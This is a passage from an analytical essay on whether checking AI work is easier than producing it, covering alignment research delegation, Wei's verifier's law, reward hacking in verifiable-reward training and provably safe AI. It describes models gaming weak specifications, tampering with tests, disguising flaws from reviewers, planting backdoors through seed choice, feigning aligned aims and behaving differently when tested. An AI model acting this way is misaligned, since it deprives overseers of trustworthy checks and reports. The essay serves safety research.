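In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth looks around his house at his keyboard, desk, refrigerator and water bottle. He estimates that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed that made his life worse, and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. But buyers don't pay to fix flaws they can't see, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. In the discussion under the post, he gives the example of a desk and screen that put his neck at an awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, gets a sore neck later, and has to work out why.

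Wentworth expects that people who delegate alignment research to AI will likewise get work that is good in the ways they know how to check and bad in ways they don't. This objection is about intent. The desk may match its description perfectly and please the buyer on the day it arrives, but still fail to do what the buyer wanted it for.

Wentworth estimated how common hidden flaws are but didn't measure it, and other people report different experiences. One commenter wrote that when they learn more about popular products, they mostly discover good features they hadn't appreciated. Wentworth agrees that his claim is testable, but he says testing it would take a lot of work because somebody would have to research many products in depth.

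Wentworth also argued that most real-world problems are outside NP. For example, he couldn't write a formal test for whether a particular fridge is the best one for him by his long-term values. Another commenter objected that this confuses two meanings of "problem". In complexity theory, a problem is a precisely stated computational task, and some of these are hard to check because checking them takes too much computation. Choosing a fridge is hard to check because nobody has written down what counts as the right answer. This supports Wentworth's wider point, since it means no theorem about NP is evidence about fridges in either direction. But it also means his two objections are about different difficulties, because a faster computer might help with a hard formal problem but would not tell him what he wants from a fridge.

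### Checking one output at a time

Christiano replied to the halting example that a requester doesn't need to judge every possible program. Suppose the requester wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall. They can see that a 12-inch pile passes. Checking a pile 6.000001 inches tall would take precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but they can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can send back any program they don't understand.

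Wentworth answered that this works less well against an adversary. A producer who wants to deceive will look for an output that seems clearly right to the requester but is wrong, rather than deliver an obviously borderline case.

Christiano accepts that an attacker has an advantage in software, because the defender has to search all the code for a single flaw that could be hidden anywhere in it. He would have another AI system search for the flaw. Finding it may be very hard, but once that system points it out, a person can usually confirm it, if necessary by carrying out the attack. He looked at entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking programs with hidden faults, and found that laypeople could recognise the faults quickly once somebody explained them.

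This reply uses the difference between "yes" and "no" in the definition of NP. An attack that works is a witness for the claim that a program has a flaw. If the second system finds no attack, the requester has no such witness that the program is safe, only evidence that depends on how good the search was. Wentworth also doubted that the absence of known counterexamples shows much, since people would tend not to notice flaws that are hard to recognise even after an explanation. Christiano suggested looking instead for flaws across a range of difficulty. If such flaws are common, people should be able to find some that take an hour to confirm, some that take ten and some that take a hundred.

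### Asking the producer for a certificate

A requester can also ask for work in a form that is easy to check. If a program should halt, the producer could supply, for each loop, a number that gets smaller on every pass and can't fall below zero, as the remainder does in Hoare's division program. A checker can then confirm that the program halts without needing a method that works for all programs.

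One of Leike's exceptions to the principle shows how much a certificate can help. He points out that it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether some binary data is an encrypted picture of a dog. If the sender also supplies the key as a certificate, the checker can decrypt the data and see whether it is a picture of a dog.

Rejecting outputs that people can't check means rejecting some correct ones. Leike imagines an AI system that writes code relying on its "intuition" that some number N is prime, but can't give evidence for it. People would have to throw the code away even if N is prime, because the system might be trying to slip in a bug. They might then have to use a slower program. Leike thinks alignment research can tolerate this kind of drawback better than a commercial product can, because an AI system that does research needn't compete in a marketplace.

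A certificate may not help with verifying intent. In a comment on Wentworth's 2024 post, a reader suggested asking the AI system for a proof that its alignment work is valid. Wentworth had already considered a proof that a certain fridge is best for him. He wrote that he couldn't check it because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about them. The proof could be logically valid and still rest on a false premise about what he wants.

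### "Easier than producing" and "easy enough"

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Wentworth's examples of household goods suggest only that checking isn't easy, whereas Christiano had claimed that it is easier than producing. A hidden flaw in a fridge counts against Christiano's claim only if building a better fridge would be easier than noticing the flaw. Another commenter made the same point about a water bottle, whose owner can tell that it doesn't leak without knowing how to make one.

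This defence of the first premise succeeds, but it doesn't support the third, because neither premise implies the other. By Leike's figures, a conference paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, so checking is at least 83 times easier for a person. But if AI systems write 10,000 papers in a month, reviewing them takes 120,000 hours, or about 750 people working full-time, which most teams can't afford.

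Checking can also be harder than producing. Phoning the clinic's 41 patients is far harder than writing "41 patients are overdue", but the clinic can spare an afternoon for the calls.

Whether a check is good enough also depends on how many errors people can tolerate. Wentworth remarked that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. He thinks delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That standard is reasonable when a producer fears being caught or when people can repair the damage, but it is much less reassuring if one undetected error could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

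Shah has another reply, which doesn't depend on checking being easy. Suppose developers will keep building more capable systems whatever alignment researchers do. If today's best AI systems are trustworthy, researchers are better off using them to align the next generation. If they aren't, people working alone probably wouldn't have succeeded either. This may be a good reason to delegate, but it isn't a reason to believe the results, because someone who accepts it still needs to know whether the systems are trustworthy.

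### Outputs that exploit the checker, and code that nobody may run

Leike warns that adversarial outputs may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones, though perhaps still easier to evaluate than to produce. In his hypothetical case, an AI system writes training code and secretly controls its source of random numbers. Researchers have shown that this is enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular signal. A reviewer who doesn't know about the technique could read the code carefully and miss the flaw. An execution check might not help either. It could confirm that training used the stated random seed, but the danger might come from how the AI system chose that seed.

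His other caveat is about feedback from the real world. Programmers usually check code by running it, but if a program might attack the computer it runs on, somebody has to review it first. Leike wonders whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it when the code can't be run first, and suggests that rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. If so, the first premise would be false for the code that people most need to check.

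An AI system's errors can become hard to find even if the system doesn't intend to deceive. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are flawed, and catch 180 of the flaws. Developers then train the system on these verdicts until reviewers find nothing wrong. If the training removes the 180 kinds of mistake that reviewers can see, 20 flawed outputs remain, and reviewers catch none of them. If the system instead learns to disguise 100 of the 180 and stops making the other 80, 120 flawed outputs remain. Reviewers record no flaws in either case. The experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues on training for approval shows that the second outcome can occur.

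Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this point to alignment research in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They assume that the AI systems aren't deliberately sabotaging anything, but still expect mistakes to be most common where reviewers are least likely to look, and to differ from human mistakes. For example, an AI doing alignment research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

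Leike argued that if people can't evaluate alignment research, even a human researcher who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, explains why evaluating an AI's research is different. People who read a colleague's paper usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do good research, so they can judge the process that produced the work as well as the work itself. They may lack this evidence for an AI system, so the same paper needs closer checking.

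### What Leike and Christiano think now

By 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic and become more optimistic, but he relied less on the general principle. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success, and made little progress. He counts automated alignment research among these tasks. He hopes people can avoid much of the difficulty by making particular parts of the research measurable.

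Leike's main example is automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and another judges the resulting conversations. He calls this very imperfect but the best available measure of alignment, and reports that Anthropic's models improved a great deal on it during 2025. He also expects people to be able to understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, because it is in their own field. Where AI systems lack good research taste, he suggests letting them try many ideas, filtering the findings, and having them replicate the most interesting ones many times. He adds that current models are the easy case, because people can still follow what they do.

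Christiano has become more worried. When he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, he cited the "continued difficulty of alignment" as one reason to fear a loss of control over AI (Raj, 2026, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A month later, BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reported that he predicts people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow. They will then have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems, which has its own risks.

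His lectures in Toronto that November were about the same difficulty. Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, summarises Christiano's view that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat and mislead people to get them. Penalties sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly, and nobody can yet rely on any of the proposed remedies. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that he listed using weaker models to supervise stronger ones among the methods not yet shown to work.

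These statements are compatible with what Christiano argued in 2022. Checking may still be easier than producing in almost every field, and Wentworth's critics were right to insist on the comparison. But the dangers Christiano now describes arise when checks aren't good enough, and a check can be inadequate even when it is much easier than producing the work.

### A version that keeps to one kind of check

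The argument becomes much stronger if it uses a single kind of check throughout and applies only to work that suits it. For alignment research, a truth check on experimental findings is a good choice:

1. Each output is a finding, which states that a described experiment gives a certain result, within a certain margin.
2. People can check whether a finding is true by repeating the experiment on fresh data, at a known cost, and this seldom passes a false finding.
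3. The research team can afford to repeat every finding that it relies on, or a large enough random sample.
4. Therefore, the team can keep the share of false findings within a limit that it has chosen.

The argument requires only that the team has the resources to run the check and can accept the check's error rate. It no longer matters whether repeating an experiment is easier than inventing it.

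Leike mentions a measure called "performance gap recovered", which researchers use to study whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of a set of questions correctly. The strong model answers 90% correctly after training on correct answers, and 81% after training on the weak supervisor's answers. In the second case, it has recovered 21 of the 30 percentage points between 60% and 90%, or 70% of the gap. If an AI researcher reports that a new method recovers 70%, a team can check the finding by running the method again on new questions.

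Sampling reduces the work of checking. Suppose AI systems deliver 1,000 findings, and the team then picks 100 at random and repeats the experiments behind them. If all 100 hold up, and repeating an experiment always exposes a false finding, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the findings are false. Almost 30 could still be false, so the team should also repeat the experiment behind any finding that an important decision depends on.

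Carlsmith gives reasons to think that a good deal of alignment research suits this treatment. He divides research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Examples from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a measurement has improved | Reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks or flatters its users |
| Empirical science | Run experiments, interpret them, and test the predictions that follow | Studying how a model's behaviour carries over to new situations |
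| Conceptual research | Think about it and argue | Identifying new kinds of threat, or judging an overall case that a system is safe |

For empirical research, Carlsmith points to sciences such as physics and biology, where experts have made clear progress and often agree. He also expects companies to work hard on evaluation, because they want to automate these sciences too. He is more worried about conceptual research, because philosophers and political thinkers have mostly had to rely on argument and still disagree about a great deal.

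He also sets a modest target. The AI researcher only has to match the best human experts, so people would be evaluating something like the work of a very good colleague rather than a superintelligence. If they can safely automate empirical research at that level, they can use it to improve how they evaluate everything else. For example, AI systems could run many experiments on which kinds of assistance help people catch mistakes. They could also study how models behave outside the tasks people can check, which would give evidence about the process behind conceptual work.

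The repaired argument supports trust in individual findings. Deciding whether to release an AI system also requires judging what the findings mean together, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that this judgement can be badly wrong even when every finding is true. Suppose a team initially thinks a new model is as likely to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) as not. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each twice as likely if the model isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers provide independent evidence, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one shared assumption, so that their evidence is either all valid or all invalid, they provide only as much evidence as a single paper, and the probability is 33%. Repeating the experiments would confirm all ten results in both cases.

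In most sciences, researchers eventually discover such a mistake because something they predicted fails to happen. Here, they might not discover it until a dangerous system has been released. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that people can reserve this judgement for themselves and leave the measurable work to AI systems, because even a simple-looking experiment involves choices about which behaviour to test and how to interpret the results.

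Carlsmith accepts that any case for a system's safety is partly conceptual. He is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy AI researcher won't require major conceptual advances, and that people can do most of the remaining conceptual work themselves. To get evidence on this, Bowkis and colleagues propose taking research problems that people solved after a model's training cutoff, having non-experts work on them with the model's help, and counting how often different review methods lead to the correct result.

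## Arguments from checkable training rewards and from proofs of safety

In Leike's argument, people do the checking with help from AI assistants, whereas in two other well-known arguments a computer program does it. According to the first of these, AI will master whatever a program can check, because developers can use the results of those checks in training. According to the second, people can keep AI systems under control by requiring a mathematical proof of safety before the systems act.

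### Wei's verifier's law

Many developers train models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program called a verifier scores each one, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The verifier might compare an answer with the known correct one or run code against tests.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, drew a general prediction from this method in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025). According to his "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

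1. If a task is easy to verify, people can write a program that scores attempts at it.
2. If a program can score attempts at a task, training can raise an AI system's scores, as long as high scores are possible.
3. An AI system that gets high scores has solved the task.
4. Therefore, AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify.

Wei argues for the first two premises. He writes that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to set up this kind of training, and that "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized". His argument also needs the third premise, which he doesn't state, though one of his five conditions for a verifiable task comes close to it. The last column of the table applies the conditions to a verifier that tests programs against the clinic's 365-day rule.

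| Condition | Wei's explanation | Does the clinic's verifier meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what good solutions are | Yes, if everyone accepts the rule |
| Fast to verify | Checking a solution takes a few seconds | Yes |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes |
| Low noise | Verdicts are as tightly correlated with quality as possible | Not if quality means calling the right patients |
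| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | Yes, by counting correctly sorted records |

Wei calls the first condition objective truth but defines it as agreement. People can agree on what would make a solution good (a good diet, for example, keeps people healthy for longer) without knowing whether they have one. They can also agree on a verdict and be wrong, as everyone who reads the clinic's file would be about Mrs Lund. Agreement helps training because it gives the verifier a fixed standard, but that standard may be bad.

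The low-noise condition is the premise that connects scores with quality. "As possible" sets no minimum for the correlation, which also depends on which attempts the verifier checks. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts before training. The verifier accepts 100 correct attempts and 5 faulty ones, and correctly rejects the other 895. Its verdict is right 995 times, so it seems to have very little noise. But if the trick behind the 5 is easier to learn than the task, the trained model might get 600 of its 1,000 attempts accepted, 500 of them by using the trick. The same verifier would then be wrong on half of the attempts.

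Training can even make a model worse at the task while its score improves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives mathematical conditions for this. To see how it can happen, suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 80% of the time, and a wrong answer that it rejects 10% of the time. The simplest form of the training strengthens an accepted answer more if the model already gives it often. One update can therefore raise the share of accepted answers from 90% to 91.4% while the share of right answers falls from 10% to 9.5%. (These figures are for a single exact policy-gradient step of size 1.)

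### Wei's examples, sorted by kind of check

Wei ranks tasks by how much work it takes to check them compared with doing them. His examples also differ in what a check would establish.

| Task | Wei's view of the work | What a check would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Trivial to check | Conformance to the rules, which also settles the truth |
| Adding two 900-digit numbers | Checking takes about as long as adding | Truth of an arithmetical statement, usually by doing the sum again |
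| A website like Instagram | Any layperson can quickly see whether it is "working properly" | The part of the owner's intent that a visitor can see |
| The facts in an essay | Checking may take longer than writing | Truth, claim by claim |
| A new diet, such as only bison and broccoli | Takes years to check | Truth about its effects on a population |

The website is the least convincing example of easy checking, because Wei compares the years it takes to build the whole site with the time it takes to check a small part of it. A visitor can see within a minute that the pages load and the photos appear. But the owner also wants the site to protect its users' passwords and to keep working with ten million visitors at once, and a minute's use doesn't show whether it does either.

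He is right that the essay and the diet are hard to check, so the law guarantees nothing about them. But a single scale from easy to hard doesn't show why they are hard to check. A faster computer would speed up the sum, but nobody can find out what a diet does over ten years without waiting or relying on other evidence.

Wei also points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it, for example by writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or a thorough set of tests for a program. The verifier then compares the answer with the key or runs the tests, so a model that reaches the right final answer by a faulty argument passes. That is fine for someone who only wants the answer, but not for someone who wants to rely on the argument.

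### The law as a prediction about scores

A more modest version of the law predicts only that AI systems will score highly on whatever check their developers use in training. This version doesn't need the third premise, and the evidence for it is good. Wei observes that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of them are easy to verify. He plausibly explains this by noting that a model can learn from a huge number of attempts when a check is fast and informative.

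The record of benchmarks is weaker evidence that ease of training is proportional to ease of checking. Wei says that a benchmark that fails his first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with the others. The law's last sentence also omits his condition about continuous reward. Finding the two large primes that multiply to a given 600-digit number is possible, and checking an answer takes an instant, but the task fails this condition because a wrong guess gives a model little idea of how to improve.

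For some tasks, the modest and ambitious readings are equivalent. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves programs by repeated guessing and checking, has worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A program can confirm that the 11 hexagons fit and measure the size of the outer one. That size is what the mathematicians want to reduce, so a better score means a better solution.

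### Training on weak specifications

A proof checker such as Dafny covers every input that the specification permits, so it would seem to be an ideal verifier. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, describes using Dafny's verdicts to train a model with 7 billion parameters to write programs that met given specifications. The model earned full reward if Dafny verified the program and a little if the program merely compiled. On tasks kept out of training, its average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%.

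Tan then read the model's answers to the five such tasks whose outputs the system had recorded. For one task, Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result be at least 0, and the model had learned to return 0 every time. Dafny correctly accepted the program because it meets its specification, even though it doesn't solve the problem.

Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification contained a function that computes it as a × b − a − b + 1. The model's program called this function and returned the result. A customer who wanted the area would be happy with this, but Tan counts it as a failure because the exercise was supposed to teach the model to devise algorithms. Whether the same program passes an intent check therefore depends on who asked for it.

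Five tasks are enough to show that the model used such tricks, but too few to show how much of the rise the tricks explain. Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 tasks from a wider collection and kept 1,149 that seemed faithful to the problem, not too revealing and not too easy. During training on these tasks, the average reward rose from 0.3% to a peak of 24.7%, then fell to 9.7% by the end. Removing easy tasks must account for some of the difference from the first experiment.

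The thesis's abstract says that a later method raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, but these figures come from different models and measures. The 9.7% is the 7-billion-parameter model's average reward for a single attempt, and the 31.1% is the share of tasks on which a 30-billion-parameter model produced a verified program within four attempts. The larger model began at 5.4%, so training on better specifications still improved it substantially.

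A defender of the law can correctly reply that it never applied to the original tasks, because they failed the low-noise condition. But this makes the law much less useful as a forecast. Dafny is a very reliable checker, and nothing in the rising scores revealed a problem. Tan found the problem by reading the programs. A developer who wants to know in advance whether training will solve a task therefore needs separate evidence about the specification.

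Other experiments from 2026 point the same way:

- In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Suppose boxes A and C are red and have the label "ship", while B and D are blue and have the label "hold". The intended answer is "ship red boxes", but "ship A and C" fits the examples equally well, and a verifier that looks only at the examples accepts it. The researchers exposed such shortcuts by checking whether an answer still works on a logically equivalent version of the task. Renaming the boxes, for instance, breaks the list but not the rule.
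- *SpecRL* (2026) covers models that learn to write specifications. An empty postcondition that is always true can earn more than a meaningful one that the verifier fails to prove, so the researchers give such empty specifications no reward.
- *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the damage directly, using a task with an exact verifier and seven versions of it that each have one fault. Training on one lenient version led to a lower true reward than training on the exact verifier in every repetition, although the loss was not always statistically significant. A second lenient version did more harm. The models were small, with 4 billion parameters, and the experiment covered one kind of task and one training method.

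### When the check itself fails

Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of how developers manage reinforcement learning, list three requirements for a verifier. Applied to training a model to write the clinic's program, they look like this:

| Requirement | A failure at the clinic | A remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Execution reliability: the check runs properly | The test computer crashes, and the system records the model's program as wrong | Discard the result and run the check again |
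| Specification adequacy: the check demands the right thing | The check asks only whether the program returns a number that is at least 0 | Strengthen the specification or drop the task |
| Verifier integrity: the model cannot interfere with the check | The model edits the file that contains the tests | Limit the model's access to files and penalise tampering |

"The verifier worked" could refer to any row of the table. In Tan's first experiment, the check ran reliably and the model did not need to tamper with it, but the specifications were inadequate. In later experiments, Tan deducted half a point for any program that changed its specification or bypassed the verifier. The penalty protects the check's integrity, but it wouldn't have stopped the model from returning 0.

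Developers can look for such faults before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes doing this by fuzzing, which means feeding the verifier many deliberately odd outputs to see whether it wrongly accepts any. For example, a poorly designed verifier might accept a program that doesn't work because it prints the expected words. Developers can also add an intent check, in which another model judges whether each attempt did what the user asked. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that this takes extra memory and computation throughout training. The judging model can also make mistakes, which training may teach the other model to exploit.

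Training a model with a flawed check may also lead it to misbehave outside the training task. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to exploit the reward in realistic coding tasks and then misbehaved elsewhere, including by pretending to share their developers' aims and attempting sabotage.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's argument from proof

Some researchers want AI systems to prove that their actions are safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that this is the only sure way to control AI systems more capable than people. In their plan, AI systems would write programs along with proofs that the programs meet their specifications, and people would choose the specifications with help from AI. Secure hardware would check the proofs. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would make nothing without a proof that it was safe. The argument runs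 as follows:

1. No AI system, however capable, can do what is provably impossible.
2. A machine can check a proof cheaply and reliably, whoever wrote it.
3. People can describe the relevant parts of the world, and the harms they want to prevent, precisely enough to prove things about them.
4. Hardware can block any action that lacks a valid proof.
5. Therefore, people can guarantee that AI systems will not cause those harms.

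The second premise is strong. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that one proof checker has only 300 lines of code. They would let AI systems write the programs and the proofs but not the checker. This partly avoids Leike's worry about deceptive outputs, because a valid proof from a deceptive AI system is as good as one from an honest system, provided it proves the right statement.

The phrase "provably impossible" in the first premise can mislead. A proof starts from a description of a system and shows that nothing fitting the description can behave in a certain way. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a lock that provably opens only with the correct key. If the description covers only the lock, the proof doesn't rule out a burglar climbing through a window. To conclude that nobody can get in, the owner needs to apply the third premise to the whole house.

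Tegmark and Omohundro recognise much of this difficulty. They list better sensors, tamper detection and limits on errors in hardware models as open research problems. Yet they also write that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", which treats a research goal as already achieved.

Their argument that there is no other path relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a statement can't be proved from a set of assumptions, then in some situation the assumptions are true and the statement is false. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI system may find that way.

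This works for a completely described computer with finitely many states, because each property then has either a proof or a counterexample. But if the description is incomplete, a situation that violates the property may fit the description and still be impossible in the real world. The clinic can't prove from its file that Mrs Lund had a check-up last month, even though she did. So a proof may be missing because the assumptions are too weak, not because the system is dangerous. People may also have failed to find a proof that exists.

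### Guarantees relative to a world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, state the claim more carefully. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the co-authors. The paper describes a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
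- A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model".

Suppose the system plans flights for a drone. The specification requires the drone to stay at least five metres from people. The world model covers how the drone moves, how fast people can run, and winds of up to 40 kilometres an hour. A proof could show that the drone will keep that distance on a planned flight whatever the people and the wind do within those limits. If a gust of 60 kilometres an hour blows the drone into someone, the proof is still valid, because it did not cover such a gust.

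The definition addresses this explicitly by requiring the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. With this bridge premise stated, the argument no longer relies on two meanings of "guarantee". The remaining question is whether the premise is true of a particular system.

This premise, like the clinic's, can fail occasionally and still be useful. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the world model goes wrong with probability at most ε in each of n steps. A system that provably satisfies its specification in the model will then satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For this formula to hold, ε has to be the maximum chance of an error at any step, given that the model has been right so far. If n is 1,000, the guaranteed probability is at least 99.9% when ε is one in a million, but only about 37% when ε is one in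 a thousand. ε doesn't come from the proof, so people have to estimate it from experience or other evidence about the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue against relying on testing alone, because testers can miss a dangerous behaviour and an AI system might behave well because it detects that it is being tested. They compare AI with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theoretical understanding later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports using explicit models, though engineers also had to learn which models match real bridges.

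### Smith on the moon and Fetzer on machines

Computer scientists and philosophers argued about the limits of proof long before anyone proposed proofs of AI safety. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with an American early-warning station in Greenland that reported a large Soviet missile attack on 5 October 1960. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers judged an attack unlikely, and nobody launched a counter-attack.

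Brian Cantwell Smith sees no reason to think that proving the warning system's program correct would have prevented the false alarm. The designers had not included the moon in their model of what radar might detect, and a specification based on the same model would have left it out too. In his account, proofs concern the relation between a program and a model, but such accidents often come from how the model relates to the world.

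He also shows how hard it is to write down an intention. Suppose someone specifies that a program must take a number C and return A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. If the specifier then rules out 1, the program returns −1 and −14. A specification for a refrigerator might cover its temperature, price and volume, but would probably not mention that the refrigerator shouldn't throw objects at people who open the door. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to stop calling such proofs "correctness" and call them "relative consistency", because they show only that a program and a specification are consistent.

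The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program verification* (1988), arguing that the idea of proving programs correct "appears to trade upon an equivocation". An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it, but a program makes a physical machine behave in certain ways, and Fetzer held that no proof can guarantee how a machine will behave.

Ten researchers protested in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter published in March 1989, that Fetzer had attacked a straw man because their field did not claim absolute certainty about programs running on hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare and the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had made such claims. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract structures, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. Nancy Leveson,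 who signed the letter, later wrote in a column, quoted in a blog post by egdaylight, that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". Smith had made a similar point in 1985.

Later replies narrowed Fetzer's claim. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, observes that if a specification is true of everything, a one-step proof shows that any program meets it, even one running on a real machine. Such a proof is possible, but it guarantees nothing useful. Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what makes a machine produce signals. This distinction lets people say that they have a proof about the program but need other evidence about the code.

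Smith's problem is more serious for AI safety than Fetzer's. Fetzer's problem is the gap between a program and its execution, which people can usually narrow by testing the hardware or running the program on several machines. Those measures would not have corrected the warning system's failure to account for the moon.

### Dickson's objections and the defenders' replies

Andrew Dickson applied similar objections to AI safety in a 2024 critique. His examples include the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal methods to look for faults in the design of its landing computer, but Dickson notes that the resulting guarantee did not cover the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. He expects the same limitation for AI systems, because the harms people fear most involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely.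 He adds that a modeller would need detailed data about the starting state of the world, and that a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that a particular machine was built to that design.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be correct without being exact. If a model predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it is right whether the temperature is 20 or 45. A model that allows for everything that could happen, and perhaps for some things that couldn't, is called a sound overapproximation. Anything proved safe under such a model is safe in reality. Such a model also needs less data about the starting state, since it has to cover a range of possibilities rather than predict one outcome.

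Her reply answers Dickson's demand for complete precision, but building a model like this can still be very hard. A model that allows people to do anything is sound, yet almost no useful action could be proved safe under it. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic dismissed the idea of building sound models that could still be used to prove anything substantial. A commenter there asked how anyone would do this for human psychology, which matters if an AI system might manipulate the people who use it.

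Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares the world with the model while the AI system is running and passes control to a simpler backup system if something unexpected happens. The same critic supports monitoring but says it would be pointless if people had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but when the guarantee is relative to a model, a monitor is useful because it looks for errors that the proof cannot detect, although it has to detect them in time to act.

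The two sides also disagree about how much the approach is meant to achieve. Dickson wrote that its supporters mostly expect proofs that reduce failure rates to zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe objected that Dalrymple and colleagues allow probabilistic specifications and require only a measurable limit on the risk. He is right about that paper, but Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, who write about AI systems that can't do what is provably impossible.

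Some disputes disappear when people choose a different specification. Proving that a machine makes no harmful DNA would require a model of what DNA does in the body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that such a model would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro has since explained that he meant a simpler specification, under which the machine makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. A proof could establish that the machine's software follows the list, though ruling out tampering would also require a model of the hardware. The board's biologists would still have to judge whether everything on the list is harmless.

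### Easier proofs and the specification bottleneck

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro divided the production of provably safe software into four steps: discovering the algorithms, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They thought the last two were the hardest and expected AI to make them much easier. This prediction has held up well, as EasyProver's results show, although proofs about Rust programs remain harder.

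Specifications have proved more difficult. Tan, whose thesis Tegmark supervised, calls specifications and proofs the two bottlenecks in formal verification. In one well-known project, a team of expert mathematicians took a month just to translate the statement of a key theorem into Lean. Tan also built a benchmark from a verified cryptography library used in the messaging service Signal, and the first results on it were weak.

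The wider programme was still at an early stage when Ammann wrote her reply. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was funding projects to test the approach, but a supporter in the discussion agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet. Ammann pointed to narrower uses in aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles. She argued that the approach deserved serious investment, without claiming that it would definitely succeed or remove all risk from AI.

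Defenders and critics agree most about ordinary software. Companies already use proofs to protect some operating systems, compilers and cryptographic programs, and Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to other systems that an AI might attack. They say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. A program that meets this specification would stop many attacks, but it would still let in an attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password. Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes formally verified tools and software, but he objects to treating them as a substitute for other AI safety work. He doubts that developers who limited themselves to such tools could compete with those building generally capable AI.
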